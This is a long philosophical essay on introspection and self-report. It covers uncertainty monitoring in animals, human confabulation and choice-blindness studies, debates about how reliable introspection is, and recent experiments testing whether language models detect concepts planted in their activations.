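Peter Carruthers denies that an animal has to represent its own mind to decline a memory test. He explains the behaviour by beliefs and desires that come in degrees. If a monkey only weakly believes that it saw a horse, it has little reason to expect success from choosing the horse, so its desire for the certain reward for declining is stronger. The strength of the belief affects the monkey's choice without the monkey having to think about the belief.

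Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, develop this into an account of risk. An animal facing a hard choice imagines the available actions, expects a poor result from answering, and prefers to opt out. They also point out that one process can monitor another without representing it. The brain monitors sights and sounds that we aren't attending to, in case one is important, but nobody thinks this involves thoughts about our perceptions.

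They support this account with research on capuchin monkeys. At first, capuchins rarely declined tests when guessing between two answers gave them a 50 per cent chance of a reward. Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie had suggested that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk than macaques. In a later experiment with six possible answers, where a guess succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, the capuchins started to decline the harder tests. This suggests that the earlier result was not due to an inability to monitor their uncertainty. But we can't tell from this whether they represent their own uncertainty or only the risk.

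Carruthers and Williams also describe a study in which adults did a task modelled on the animal experiments and separately reported how confident they were about their answers. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as others on the animal-style task but worse at reporting their confidence. The result fits Carruthers's view that we judge our own minds with the abilities we use to interpret other people. He and Williams admit that there could instead be two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to believe it.

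Proust thinks there are two kinds of metacognition. In the kind she calls procedural, a person monitors a mental activity without using any concept of it. The cues include how quickly an answer comes to mind and how many alternatives come with it. These cues concern the process of remembering, not what the person remembers, and they produce feelings, such as uncertainty, that guide what the person does. In one experiment Proust cites, children of three and a half looked longer at faces expressing high confidence when they had remembered an item correctly. But their explicit reports of confidence did not differ between items they had remembered and items they hadn't.

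Proust also cites a study in which infants aged 12 and 18 months pointed to one of two boxes to show where they thought a toy was. The toy was out of reach inside the box, so the experimenters could measure how long each infant kept searching. How long they searched depended both on whether they had pointed to the correct box and on how long ago they had seen the toy. Proust argues that if infants were simply searching longer when their memories were stronger, only the delay should matter. That doesn't seem right, because one infant may remember better than another after the same delay, and so point correctly and also search longer. The result is therefore compatible with Carruthers's view.

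A study of monkeys playing for tokens is harder to explain as avoidance of difficult questions. The monkeys lost all their tokens if they answered wrongly, but they could cash them in before answering. Cashing in took time, and they still had to answer the question. They often cashed in when uncertain, which suggests they were weighing their chance of failure against what they stood to lose. Carruthers could accept this too and call it an assessment of risk.

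Carruthers and Ritchie asked whether an uncertain animal feels bad about the chance of being wrong or about the chance of missing a reward. The rat experiments can't easily separate these, because a rat gets water only if it chose correctly. Proust points out that orbitofrontal cell activity predicted accuracy, not the reward a rat would expect from past experience with the odour. But the activity might still have reflected how likely water was on that particular trial.

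Proust thinks feelings of uncertainty have the function of monitoring how well the animal's own processing is going, whereas Carruthers thinks they are directed at the world. This disagreement is substantive, but the two sides are closer than their terms suggest. Proust agrees that these feelings don't represent mental states as mental states, and Langland-Hassan observes in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that whether an animal needs metacognition to decline a test depends on what we take metacognition to require.

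### A poor memory or a difficult test

The signal could still be about the difficulty of the task rather than the animal. The rats' mistakes count strongly against this if "difficulty" means something an outsider could read off the stimulus, such as how even an odour mixture is. But a test can also be difficult for a monkey because it has forgotten the picture, and then a signal that the test will go badly would lead to the same declines as a signal that the monkey doesn't remember.

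An experimenter might try to separate a signal about memory from a signal about the coming test by teaching monkeys that a red border means the test pictures will be almost identical. A monkey that saw the border should then expect to do worse, though it would remember the original picture just as well. The border should therefore change a signal about the test but not one about memory. The monkey would probably decline more often in either case, because it could combine a signal about its memory with what it had learned about the border. The experimenter would therefore need a second measure, perhaps recordings of the monkey's brain.

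Hampton (2019) still thinks that some monkey behavior appears to depend on introspecting private states, but a monkey could assess its memory in several ways. It might call up an image of the picture and decline the test if the image is faint. It could then be attending only to the picture, as someone looking through fog attends to a house and not to her own eyesight. The monkey might instead detect that it has a memory without knowing what the memory is of. Such a signal would carry no information about the picture, so it is hard to see what it could be about except the monkey's own memory.

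## People who misreport their reasons and experiences

People readily explain their choices, and an experimenter who has controlled what might influence a choice can check whether the explanation is right. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued from evidence of this kind that people are often wrong about why they did something, and that even their correct explanations don't come from introspection.

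According to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, researchers in a shopping mall pretended to carry out a consumer survey and asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and people generally dismissed the idea that it had affected their choice even when the researchers suggested it.

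Some of these people must have been wrong, but we can't tell which ones. Suppose 40 out of 100 people chose the right-most pair and 10 chose the left-most. If position had made no difference, about 25 would have chosen each of the four pairs, so position probably affected at least 15 of the 40. The others might have chosen the same pair wherever it lay.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain a response often use common theories of human behaviour to judge what would plausibly cause such a response, without consulting any memory of how it came about. The feel of the fabric is a plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings, unlike the pair's place in a row. Position effects are also hard to guess. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists other experiments in which people choosing among pens or chairs favoured the middle one.

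Explanations that rest on common theories can still be correct. A woman who blames her bad mood on a sleepless night may be right, but a friend who knew about the night would have given the same explanation. She would probably also have blamed the night if the real cause had been a stuffy office. Even if her report is true, it doesn't track the cause of her mood, and she has no privileged access to that cause.

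People may even mistake an effect for a cause. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed people one of two interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke English with a European accent. Those who saw him being friendly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw him being cold found them irritating. Someone in the second group could easily say that she disliked him because of his accent, when the accent irritated her because he was cold.

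### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for choosing the rejected face, and some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that only that face had.

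The British Psychological Society reports that these explanations were no less detailed, emotional or confident than explanations of real choices. Petter Johansson, who led the research, told the society that interviews afterwards ruled out that people had noticed the swaps but been afraid to mention them. His doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), describes a similar effect for the taste and smell of two consumer goods, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

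*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Unlike the stocking study, the method can show that a particular person is mistaken. If a man chose a woman without earrings but says he chose her for her earrings, he must be wrong. But if he says he chose her for her kind face, he may be giving his real reason, since both women could have kind faces.

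Even the man who mentions earrings isn't wrong about everything. He didn't choose the woman in the photo he is holding, and her earrings weren't his reason for choosing anyone. But he may well like earrings, and he may find this woman attractive as he looks at her.

People also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected an outcome they had wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached it through an incorrect action. Rejecting it also changed what they preferred later. So a mistaken report may help create the preference it describes, and this may help make a later report of that preference correct. The original choice doesn't change, though, and the experimenter has a record of it.

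### Causes, memories and present experience

These experiments are better evidence about reports of causes than about reports of present experience. If position led a shopper to choose the right-most stockings, she would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order. She can't discover this by attending to her experience, however carefully, because it concerns what she would have done in a situation she wasn't in. The researchers can find out whether position affects shoppers as a group by comparing how often people choose each position.

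The shopper may still know exactly how the stockings feel to her. If she says the last pair is softer, she is wrong about the stockings, since all the pairs are the same. But the pair's position may have made it feel softer to her, and she may have chosen it for that reason. In that case, "I chose it because it felt softer" is true, although it leaves out the effect of position.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a study by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people were wrong about a state, not just about its cause. People who wrote an essay against their own view, believing they had freely chosen to do so, tended to move towards the view in the essay. Asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their present view all along, although their answers from that time showed otherwise. People who hadn't gone through this procedure remembered their earlier views accurately.

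This self-report is clearly false, but only because the person misremembered. The case shows that a person's past attitude does not depend on what they now say about it. To find out whether the same is true of present experience, we need cases in which people are wrong about what they are experiencing as they report it.

### Schwitzgebel on anger, vision and thought

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people misreport their own experiences in many cases. For example, his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely reflects and denies it, but he thinks he is usually wrong when this happens, because his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

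One could reply that he was angry but didn't feel angry, and so was wrong about his emotion but not about his experience. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to assume this happens every time. But the example gives little reason to think he felt angry on any particular occasion, because his face could show anger whether or not he felt it.

Schwitzgebel's example from vision is stronger. Many people who look at a desk say they see a wide area of it clearly at once, with all its shapes and colours sharply defined. But we see fine detail only in the central one or two degrees of the visual field, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel borrows a demonstration from Daniel Dennett. If you look straight ahead and slowly move a playing card in from the side, you will probably have to bring it almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen.

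This shows that people overestimate how well they can see, which isn't quite the same as being wrong about their experience. The visual system might fill in the edges of the scene from memory, so that they look sharp even though we can't identify a card there. Schwitzgebel therefore asks people to let their eyes wander over the cover of a book while paying attention to how the parts they aren't looking at appear. Most of them come to think that the clear area is tiny and constantly moving, and that they were mistaken before.

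He suspects people make the mistake because of how they check. Someone who wonders whether the stapler on her desk looks clear turns her eyes towards it, and then it looks clear. The same happens with the pen. She concludes that both looked clear all along, much as a child might think the light in the fridge is always on.

Schwitzgebel's argument from disagreement doesn't depend on his being right about vision. He recalls a 2002 seminar where philosophers spent a week discussing the experience of thinking, including whether it involves anything beyond mental images, inner speech and feelings such as confidence. At the end, 17 said it does and eight said it doesn't. They wouldn't have disagreed about whether there was a table in the room. If their experiences were alike, one group was badly wrong about their own thinking, which they could examine all week.

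Philosophers can disagree for decades about what their own experience is like. Spener's *Introspecting in the Twentieth Century* describes how H. H. Price, reflecting in 1932 on seeing a tomato, could not doubt that something red and round existed at that moment. He took this to be a sense datum, not the tomato. Critics of this theory found it equally obvious that their experience presented them with ordinary objects. Some philosophers said their opponents disagreed because they were biased by a theory or hadn't examined their experience carefully enough.

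The argument assumes that people's experiences don't differ in the same way as their reports. Schwitzgebel points out that human bodies and behaviour vary only within limits, so it would be surprising if some people saw a hundred degrees of the scene clearly and others only two, without any matching difference in their eyes or in what they could do. If reflecting on an experience changes it, and each person accurately reports the altered experience, then someone who does the exercise with the book and changes her mind was right both times, but failed to notice that her visual experience had changed completely.

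### Picking out an experience and saying what it is

Tim Bayne is more optimistic in *Introspective Insecurity*. He distinguishes picking out an experience from classifying it. Someone can pick out a thing in the sky without knowing it is a bird, and they might similarly be able to attend to a feeling without knowing what sort of feeling it is. Bayne thinks people can usually at least pick out their experiences, even when they can't classify them.

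He doubts that Schwitzgebel's difficult questions always reveal a failure of introspection. A man may be unable to say whether he feels bored, anxious or irritated because his feeling is a mixture that none of these words fits. Similarly, the philosophers at the seminar may have meant different things by "experience". If one reserved the word for states that resemble seeing or hearing and another used it more broadly, they could have given opposite answers while having the same experiences.

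Bayne thinks this explains the disagreement about thought at least as well as introspective error does. Schwitzgebel replies that the people involved don't see their dispute as verbal, and that he remains unsure when he introspects. His uncertainty doesn't settle the question, because someone can also be unsure whether a word applies to something she knows perfectly well. The best test would be for both sides to describe their thinking without the disputed word, but they might then disagree about the words they used instead.

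In the case of the playing card, Bayne points out that people correctly report that they can't see the card in sharp detail. Their mistake is a general belief about their vision, which they formed by combining many separate glances. People discover this mistake by attending to how the card looks, so Schwitzgebel's own evidence relies on introspection.

This explains well where the mistake comes from, but the report is still mistaken. Someone who looks at her desk and says "I can see all of this clearly at once" is sincerely trying to describe her present experience. If she says it because each thing looks clear when she moves her eyes to it, her report is still false.

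Bayne also objects that Schwitzgebel generalises from hard cases. Schwitzgebel admits that it is difficult to be wrong about the colour one seems to see when looking directly at a bright red object, but says that relying only on such cases would bias the argument. Bayne replies that relying only on hard cases would bias it too. He suggests that a judgement about experience is more secure when a corresponding judgement about the world supports it. A person who reports experiencing a red tomato can usually also judge that there is a red tomato in front of her. If she only imagines the tomato, her report has no such support.

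Schwitzgebel wonders whether he says that his burrito tastes cheesy partly because he knows it has cheese in it. If so, his report might reflect what he knows about the ingredients rather than how the burrito tastes. Illusions help to separate how something seems from what a person knows about it. Someone who has measured two lines and knows that they are equal may still report that the top one looks longer. She can't be inferring how they look from what she now believes about their length.

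Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, defend a kind of introspection that doesn't classify anything. A cat that lacks the concept of toast can smell burning toast without being aware that toast is burning. Similarly, they argue, we can be aware of our hunger (thing-introspection) without being aware *that* we are hungry (fact-introspection), which would require the concept of hunger.

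On one view, familiar mistakes in introspection come from applying the wrong concept. A patient whose dentist is drilling an anaesthetised tooth may first think he feels a dull pain, then realise it is only pressure. The sensation need not have changed, and he may have been fully aware of it the whole time. Someone who expects orange drink but sips chocolate milk may be too surprised to say what she tastes, although she does taste it.

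However, a report that one is hungry or in pain does classify something. Awareness without concepts cannot be true or false, so Giustina and Kriegel call it reliable in the special sense that it is rarely the source of the error when a belief based on it is false. The patient could be perfectly aware of the pressure in his tooth and still misreport it as pain.

Giustina and Kriegel add that thing-introspection can't go wrong if a certain theory of consciousness is true. On that theory, an experience is reddish because it represents itself as reddish. The character of an experience would then be representation-dependent in Mandik's sense, so the patient's awareness of his sensation couldn't be mistaken. But his spoken report would still be independent of the sensation.

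### Scoring a report without a second look

Schwitzgebel suspects that people are so confident about their experience because nobody ever shows them to be wrong. Nobody can check a person's report of a headache by looking at the headache. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the problem of calibration. To calibrate introspection, we would have to find out when it works and what sorts of things people can learn about themselves from it.

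Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, argues that ordinary life gives us more feedback than Schwitzgebel thinks. For example, a birdwatcher points her binoculars at a distant bird, judges whether things look fuzzy, and turns the focus until they look sharp. If she regularly succeeds, a natural explanation is that she knows how things look to her. Spener calls abilities like this introspection-reliant. She thinks we can reasonably treat an introspective judgement as knowledge if doing so helps explain how someone can exercise such an ability in her present situation.

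The person need not use the ability. A woman in a restaurant who judges correctly that she is only slightly hungry is able to order the right amount, even if she leaves before the waiter arrives. Over many meals, she learns how far she can rely on such judgements. If she often leaves a bite or wants a little more, she can probably tell whether she is slightly, moderately or very hungry, but not much more precisely. She may also learn that she judges badly when she is distracted.

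In this way, success and failure can show how precise a report is likely to be. To focus her binoculars, the birdwatcher has to distinguish sharp from fuzzy in some detail, but she doesn't need to know how wide the clear part of her visual field is. Her success therefore gives us no reason to trust her about its width. Spener accepts this. She thinks introspection is most successful with everyday matters such as headaches and hunger, and we shouldn't expect it to settle theoretical disputes about the nature of experience.

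Bayne notes that it isn't obvious how many abilities depend on introspection. A birdwatcher might turn the focus until the bird's outline is sharp without thinking about her own experience, just as a camera can focus itself without having any. Spener needs to claim only that people sometimes focus by judging how things look, which seems plausible. But we couldn't tell from their success at focusing when they do it that way.

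We could learn more by also asking for reports. Suppose an optician fits a woman with lenses that blur her vision by different amounts and asks her how blurred a row of letters looks. She knows that the letters haven't changed, so she isn't describing them. If her answers follow the strength of the lenses, they could be tracking the blur she experiences, but they could equally be tracking the lenses, just as the diarist's "S" followed his blood pressure.

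Now suppose that her eyes gradually adjust and bring the image on her retina into better focus. She says that the letters look sharper, and she can read smaller ones. Her report, her reading and the state of her eyes now agree with each other, although the lenses are as strong as before. None of them directly measures her experience, but it would be a strange coincidence if they changed together and her experience, which her report is supposed to describe, had nothing to do with it.

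When the measures disagree, it is harder to know which to believe. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues in which people took a series of electric shocks and then agreed to take more. Some had been given a good reason to continue, and others a poor one. Those with a poor reason showed a weaker electrical skin response to the second series and learned faster during it, but they didn't report significantly less pain than the others.

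Zimbardo and colleagues thought that people with little reason to continue had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. If the shocks did hurt them less, their reports didn't show it. But perhaps the shocks hurt just as much, and these people were only less agitated. Skin response reflects general arousal, so it can change while pain stays the same. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how changing the pain in another way, such as with a numbing cream, affects the skin response and the reports.

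We trust many bodily measures of pain or fear only because they usually agree with what people say, but using them to correct some reports need not be circular. People could tell hot from cold by touch before they had thermometers, and a thermometer can now show someone that a bowl of water is lukewarm although it feels hot to a hand that has just been in the snow. We can trust the thermometer over the hand because it also agrees with other thermometers and with when water freezes and boils. Similarly, a bodily measure of pain would have to fit with several other causes and effects of pain before it could overrule a sincere report.

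Some reports can't be checked this way because they have too few connections to reasoning, behavior or the body. The philosophers who believed that thinking has an experience of its own don't seem to reason or behave differently from those who denied it, and we don't know of any bodily difference between them. So we can't tell whether either group is wrong, though one may be.

When an experimenter shows a man the photograph he really chose, his mistake is evidence that what he chose didn't depend on what he said. Without such discoveries, we have much less reason to believe that there is a separate fact that could make a report correct. The 17 philosophers may have noticed something that the other eight missed, or the two groups may only have described the same thinking differently.

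## A language model with a concept planted in its activity

Researchers can change the activity inside a language model while it is running, without changing the text it is reading, and ask it whether anything has happened. This is close to putting a thought into a man's head and asking whether he notices it. An experimenter can't do that to him, though she can swap his photograph and record which face he chose.

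A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, a token's list can draw on the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bank" may differ after "river" and after "savings". The model uses the last token's list, after the final layer, to compute a score for every token that could come next. It adds a likely one to the text and repeats the process. The numbers in these lists are called the model's activations.

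Researchers can find a pattern of activations that goes with a concept by comparing a model's activations on different texts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave a model prompts such as "Tell me about bread". He recorded the activations just before the model began to answer and subtracted the average activations for other words. In an invented example with only three numbers, the activations might be (2, 5, 1) for bread and average (1, 2, 1) for other words. The difference, (1, 3, 0), is a direction that stands for bread. To plant bread at double strength while the model processes an unrelated text, a researcher adds (2, 6, 0) to the activations already there. If those were (0, 1, 4), they become (2, 7, 4), and the later layers work with the changed numbers.

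The optician could choose the lenses but not the blur the woman experienced. A researcher who plants a concept knows exactly which numbers she added and where, and can run the same text again without them, so she doesn't need the model's report to find out what state it is in. But saying that those numbers amount to a thought about bread is an interpretation, and the evidence for it is the numbers' effects. For example, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked in *Latent Introspection* (2026) that adding their direction for "cat" while a model was writing led it to bring up cats.

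### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He counts a model as introspectively aware of some aspect of its internal state if it can describe that aspect in a way that meets four criteria:

- accuracy: the description is true;
- grounding: the description causally depends on the aspect it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description;
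- internality: this dependence doesn't run through text that the model has already produced;
- metacognitive representation: the description comes from an internal representation of the state as a state, and doesn't just translate the state into words.

A model that describes itself as a "transformer-based language model" is right, but only because it learned this description in training, so the description isn't grounded. A model that keeps writing about the sea might conclude from its own sentences that it is preoccupied with the sea, much as a woman might learn from a mirror that she is angry. This conclusion fails the test of internality.

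Lindsey's last criterion requires the model to have registered that it has a particular thought, and not just to have finished a sentence. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while strengthening activity that makes it likely to write "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then add "love" only because that word now has the highest score. This answer would not meet the criterion. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that a model meets it. He tests for it indirectly by asking whether the model detects any unexpected thought, because activity that stands for love has no obvious connection with the word "yes".

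A report can be correct without meeting this criterion, as avowals can on Bar-On's account. "I am thinking about love" could likewise be true and depend on the activity it describes. But the same activity would also have led the model to finish "My favourite word is" with "love", so we would have little reason to treat only the first sentence as being about the model's activity.

### What a "yes" is worth

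Lindsey tested nine Claude models. In the prompt, he explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's activity, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Another language model judged the responses, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and answered yes before mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, with that layer about two thirds of the way through the model. When he planted nothing, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

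The failures varied. When he planted "ocean", the model once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The planted activity had affected what the model wrote, but the model denied detecting it. In another case, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd and then changed its answer to yes. That answer was correct, but the model may have reached it by reading its own words.

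Some successful answers also included details that the experiment could not check. After Lindsey planted the concept "constellations", the model named it correctly but added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly. Lindsey warns that such additions may be invented.

Suppose a model reports a planted concept in 20 of 100 trials where one was planted, and in 1 of 100 control trials where none was. These figures are invented but close to the results for Opus 4.1. If the two kinds of trial are equally likely, a "yes" is right 20 times out of 21, or about 95 per cent of the time. A "no" is much less useful. The model answers "no" in 80 planted trials and 99 controls, so after a "no" the chance that a concept was planted is still about 45 per cent, only slightly below the initial 50 per cent.

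How likely a "yes" is to be correct also depends on how often a concept is planted. If researchers planted a concept in one trial in a hundred, the same model's "yes" would be right only about 17 per cent of the time. We also can't be sure that the false alarm rate is zero, because a model that gives false alarms 1 per cent of the time has better than a one in three chance of giving none in 100 control trials.

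Opus 4.1 rarely if ever reports a planted thought when there is none, but it usually fails to report one when there is. Its reports so far meet one of the two conditions for tracking much better than the other. This is roughly the opposite fault to that of the woman who says "fine, thanks" even when she is ill.

A model's answer "I detect an injected thought about bread" implies that something unusual is happening in its activity, that a researcher caused it, and that it concerns bread. The answer could be correct on some of these points but not others.

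### Saying yes and naming the concept

A planted concept might make a model more likely to say yes to anything. If so, its "yes" would be a side effect of the planting, not a report. Lindsey checked this by planting the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no", and it didn't say yes any more often. He also considered whether the planted activity led the model to claim a detection as a way of mentioning the concept. To test this, he invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the planted concept without claiming a detection. It still detected 18 per cent of the planted concepts.

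Smaller models don't always pass the first check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports planting concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and asking it questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" The planted concepts also shifted its answers to these questions towards "yes", so its "yes" to the question about injected thoughts was poor evidence that it had detected one. The paper acknowledges that larger models may not have this problem. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) also found that answers to yes-or-no questions partly reflected a general shift towards "yes", though harder tests involving ten sentences still gave positive results.

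In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), studied what makes Gemma 3 27B, a model that other researchers can download and examine, answer "yes". They found that the model answers "no" by default, and that features in later layers, which they call gates, promote this answer. When someone plants a concept, very many weaker features in earlier layers respond and together suppress the gates.

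When the researchers reset the main gates to the activity they had in a control trial, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's answer, so that it had already said yes and only had to name the concept. It then named the right concept 57.7 per cent of the time when the gates were left alone and 46.2 per cent of the time when they were reset. So the model could lose most of its ability to detect a concept while keeping most of its ability to name it.

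This fits the case of the calm ocean, and it makes naming the concept less impressive than it sounds. Macar and colleagues point out that if someone adds a direction for bread in a late layer, it is no surprise that the model can produce the word "bread". Detection is more interesting because the model has to respond to whether its activity fits the rest of the text.

Training strongly affects detection. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 42 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. The trained model almost never gave false alarms. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, the trained model's detection rate for concepts planted at moderate strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from none to 7.3 per cent. If a concept is planted in half of trials, the chance that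 a "no" is wrong falls from 47 to 28 per cent. Many of the original denials therefore seem to have come from a trained reluctance to report internal states, not from a lack of information about them.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when they planted a concept during one turn of a conversation and removed it before the model answered, so the model had to rely on stored activations from the earlier turn. Macar and colleagues report that detection in this experiment rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such a model.

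A model can also detect a planted concept but name the wrong one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that the models they tested often did this, falling back on common words such as "apple". If a model says it detects a thought about apples when someone has planted "orchids", it is right that a thought was planted but wrong about its content. Lindsey got similar results when he planted random numbers that stood for no known concept. At a high strength, Opus 4.1 claimed to detect a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named had no discernible pattern. Opus 4.1 did better in Lindsey's main experiment, where success required naming the right concept.

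### Strange text and strange activity

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that two well-known kinds of experiment don't show that a model can monitor its internal states. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short sentences about actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", some of which described wrongdoing. For each sentence, they measured the model's activity along a chosen direction and used the result to assign one of two labels. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one, which it often did correctly.

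The label described the model's activity, but it might be possible to infer the label from the sentence alone. If the direction separates kind acts from cruel ones, the model only has to learn which label goes with cruelty. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. In one version of the task, the classifier predicted the labels about as well as the model did. In another, they shuffled the labels used to find the direction, so the direction no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The model's accuracy then fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

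They found the same weakness in a study of what a model "believes". The study compared how strongly the model's activity represented an answer it had learned, such as Paris for the capital of France, and a false one from the prompt, such as Rome. Given examples, Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time when predicting which of three levels the learned answer had reached. A classifier given only the representations of words such as "France" and "Rome" was right 57 per cent of the time.

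So the model's success isn't evidence of privileged access, just as a person's blaming a bad mood on a sleepless night isn't. But the model's failure with shuffled labels doesn't show that it has no access to its activity. A person can report a toothache but not the combined activity of a thousand nerve cells chosen at random. Similarly, the model may be unable to report a direction in its activity that matches nothing meaningful.

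Singh and colleagues also re-examine Lindsey's experiment. Besides planting concepts and running controls, they ran trials in which they changed nothing inside the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a word, couldn't stop thinking about it and had to work it into every answer. Gemma 3 27B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. It reported an injected thought in 10.9 per cent of planted trials, in none of the controls and in 48.5 per cent of the trials with the obsessive prompts. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model may be detecting that something is odd, rather than that someone has altered its activations.

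This result is hard to interpret because the prompt didn't offer the text as a possible cause. A page of instructions to obsess about bread presumably changes the model's activity too, and may well make it more related to bread than usual. If so, the model could be right that its activity was unusually related to bread and wrong only about the cause, as people often are about their own states.

The researchers therefore ran a version in which the model could also answer that the text had manipulated it. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one wording of the prompt.

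| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Planted a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model answered "injected thought" more than twice as often after a planted concept as after obsessive text, so this answer gives some information about the cause. But it also attributed the effect to the text more often when the researchers had planted a concept than when they had manipulated the text, which is hard to explain if it could tell the two causes apart. The other models did no better, and results varied widely between concepts.

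None of these models was Claude, whose activations outsiders can't alter. The choice of layer may also matter. Singh and colleagues got their reported result for Gemma by planting concepts at layer 8, whereas Macar and colleagues found that layer 37 worked best. A model might confuse altered activations with odd text when the change is in the early layers, which process the words, but tell them apart when the change is in later layers.

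Singh and colleagues also have an objection that would apply whatever the results were. A model uses its own activations for every task, including judging whether a film review is favourable, but nobody thinks it is introspecting when it does that. Singh and colleagues think introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that takes a representation of the model's own processing as its input and can fail separately. If this second process failed, the model might still give right answers while being wrong about how likely they were to be right. Something like this happened to the rats that still sorted odours normally but whose waiting times no longer matched their confidence.

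This is close to Armstrong's idea of an inner scanner, and it is a reasonable meaning of "introspection". But a self-report can be correct and grounded without a separate process, as George's answer about Lisbon was. A separate process would add a place where the link between the state and the report could break.

### Finding the altered word

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a list of ten words. They planted a concept at one of the ten positions, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". The text was the same whether or not they had planted a concept, and they scored only the model's first choice of label, before it had written anything it could read back. A general tendency to say yes couldn't help the model choose position 6 over position 3.

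The researchers tried digits, letters and number words as labels, in the usual order and shuffled. On average, the three models they tested chose the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of planted trials, where guessing among the ten positions would give 10 per cent. The models were less consistent about whether a concept had been planted at all. With shuffled digits, LLaMA-3.1-8B named a position for 26 of the 30 prompts with no planted concept, though it still found the right position in about 36 per cent of planted trials. In that setting, the researchers could learn something from its answer about where a concept was, but very little about whether one had been planted.

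Zou and colleagues traced these answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Changing the output of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model named a position at all. Changing the output of one or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly affected which position it named. The researchers also combined the gate heads' output from a trial with a concept at one position with the router heads' output from a trial with a concept at another. The models named the position from the router heads' trial about 38 to 40 per cent of the time, and the position from the gate heads' trial 3 to 5 per cent of the time.

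The researchers also planted a concept at one position and made the router heads attend to a different one. Averaged over the ways of labelling the words, all three models most often answered with the position the heads had been redirected to, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. This answer was wrong, because the planted activity was still at the original position. When the researchers reset the gate heads instead, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the planted activity was still there.

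The researchers' intervention is like surgery that could separate a person's state from her report of it. The planted state can be present without the report, and the model can report a position where nothing is planted. Whether "position 6" is correct therefore doesn't depend on the model's giving that answer.

It is less clear that this answers Singh and colleagues. Zou and colleagues don't see anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection, because they count a model as having access to an internal state if it detects an unusual change in its own activity without reading about it or seeing its effects in what it has written. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "introspection". Zou and colleagues also offer evidence that the models don't respond to every kind of anomaly. When they replaced one of the ten words in the text with the word for a concept and planted nothing,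 the models named the altered position in at most about 11 per cent of trials. When they planted random directions of the same size, accuracy was below 7 per cent in every model.

The test with replaced words is weaker than it looks, because the list already consisted of unrelated words and one more would hardly stand out, unlike a page of instructions to obsess about bread. The test with random directions is better, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers searched a large vocabulary for the 300 concepts whose positions the models found most accurately and didn't select the random directions in this way. Many ordinary concepts also did badly. The result does show that the size of the disturbance isn't enough to explain the reports, but nobody asked the models which concept was there, so it doesn't show that they could have said.

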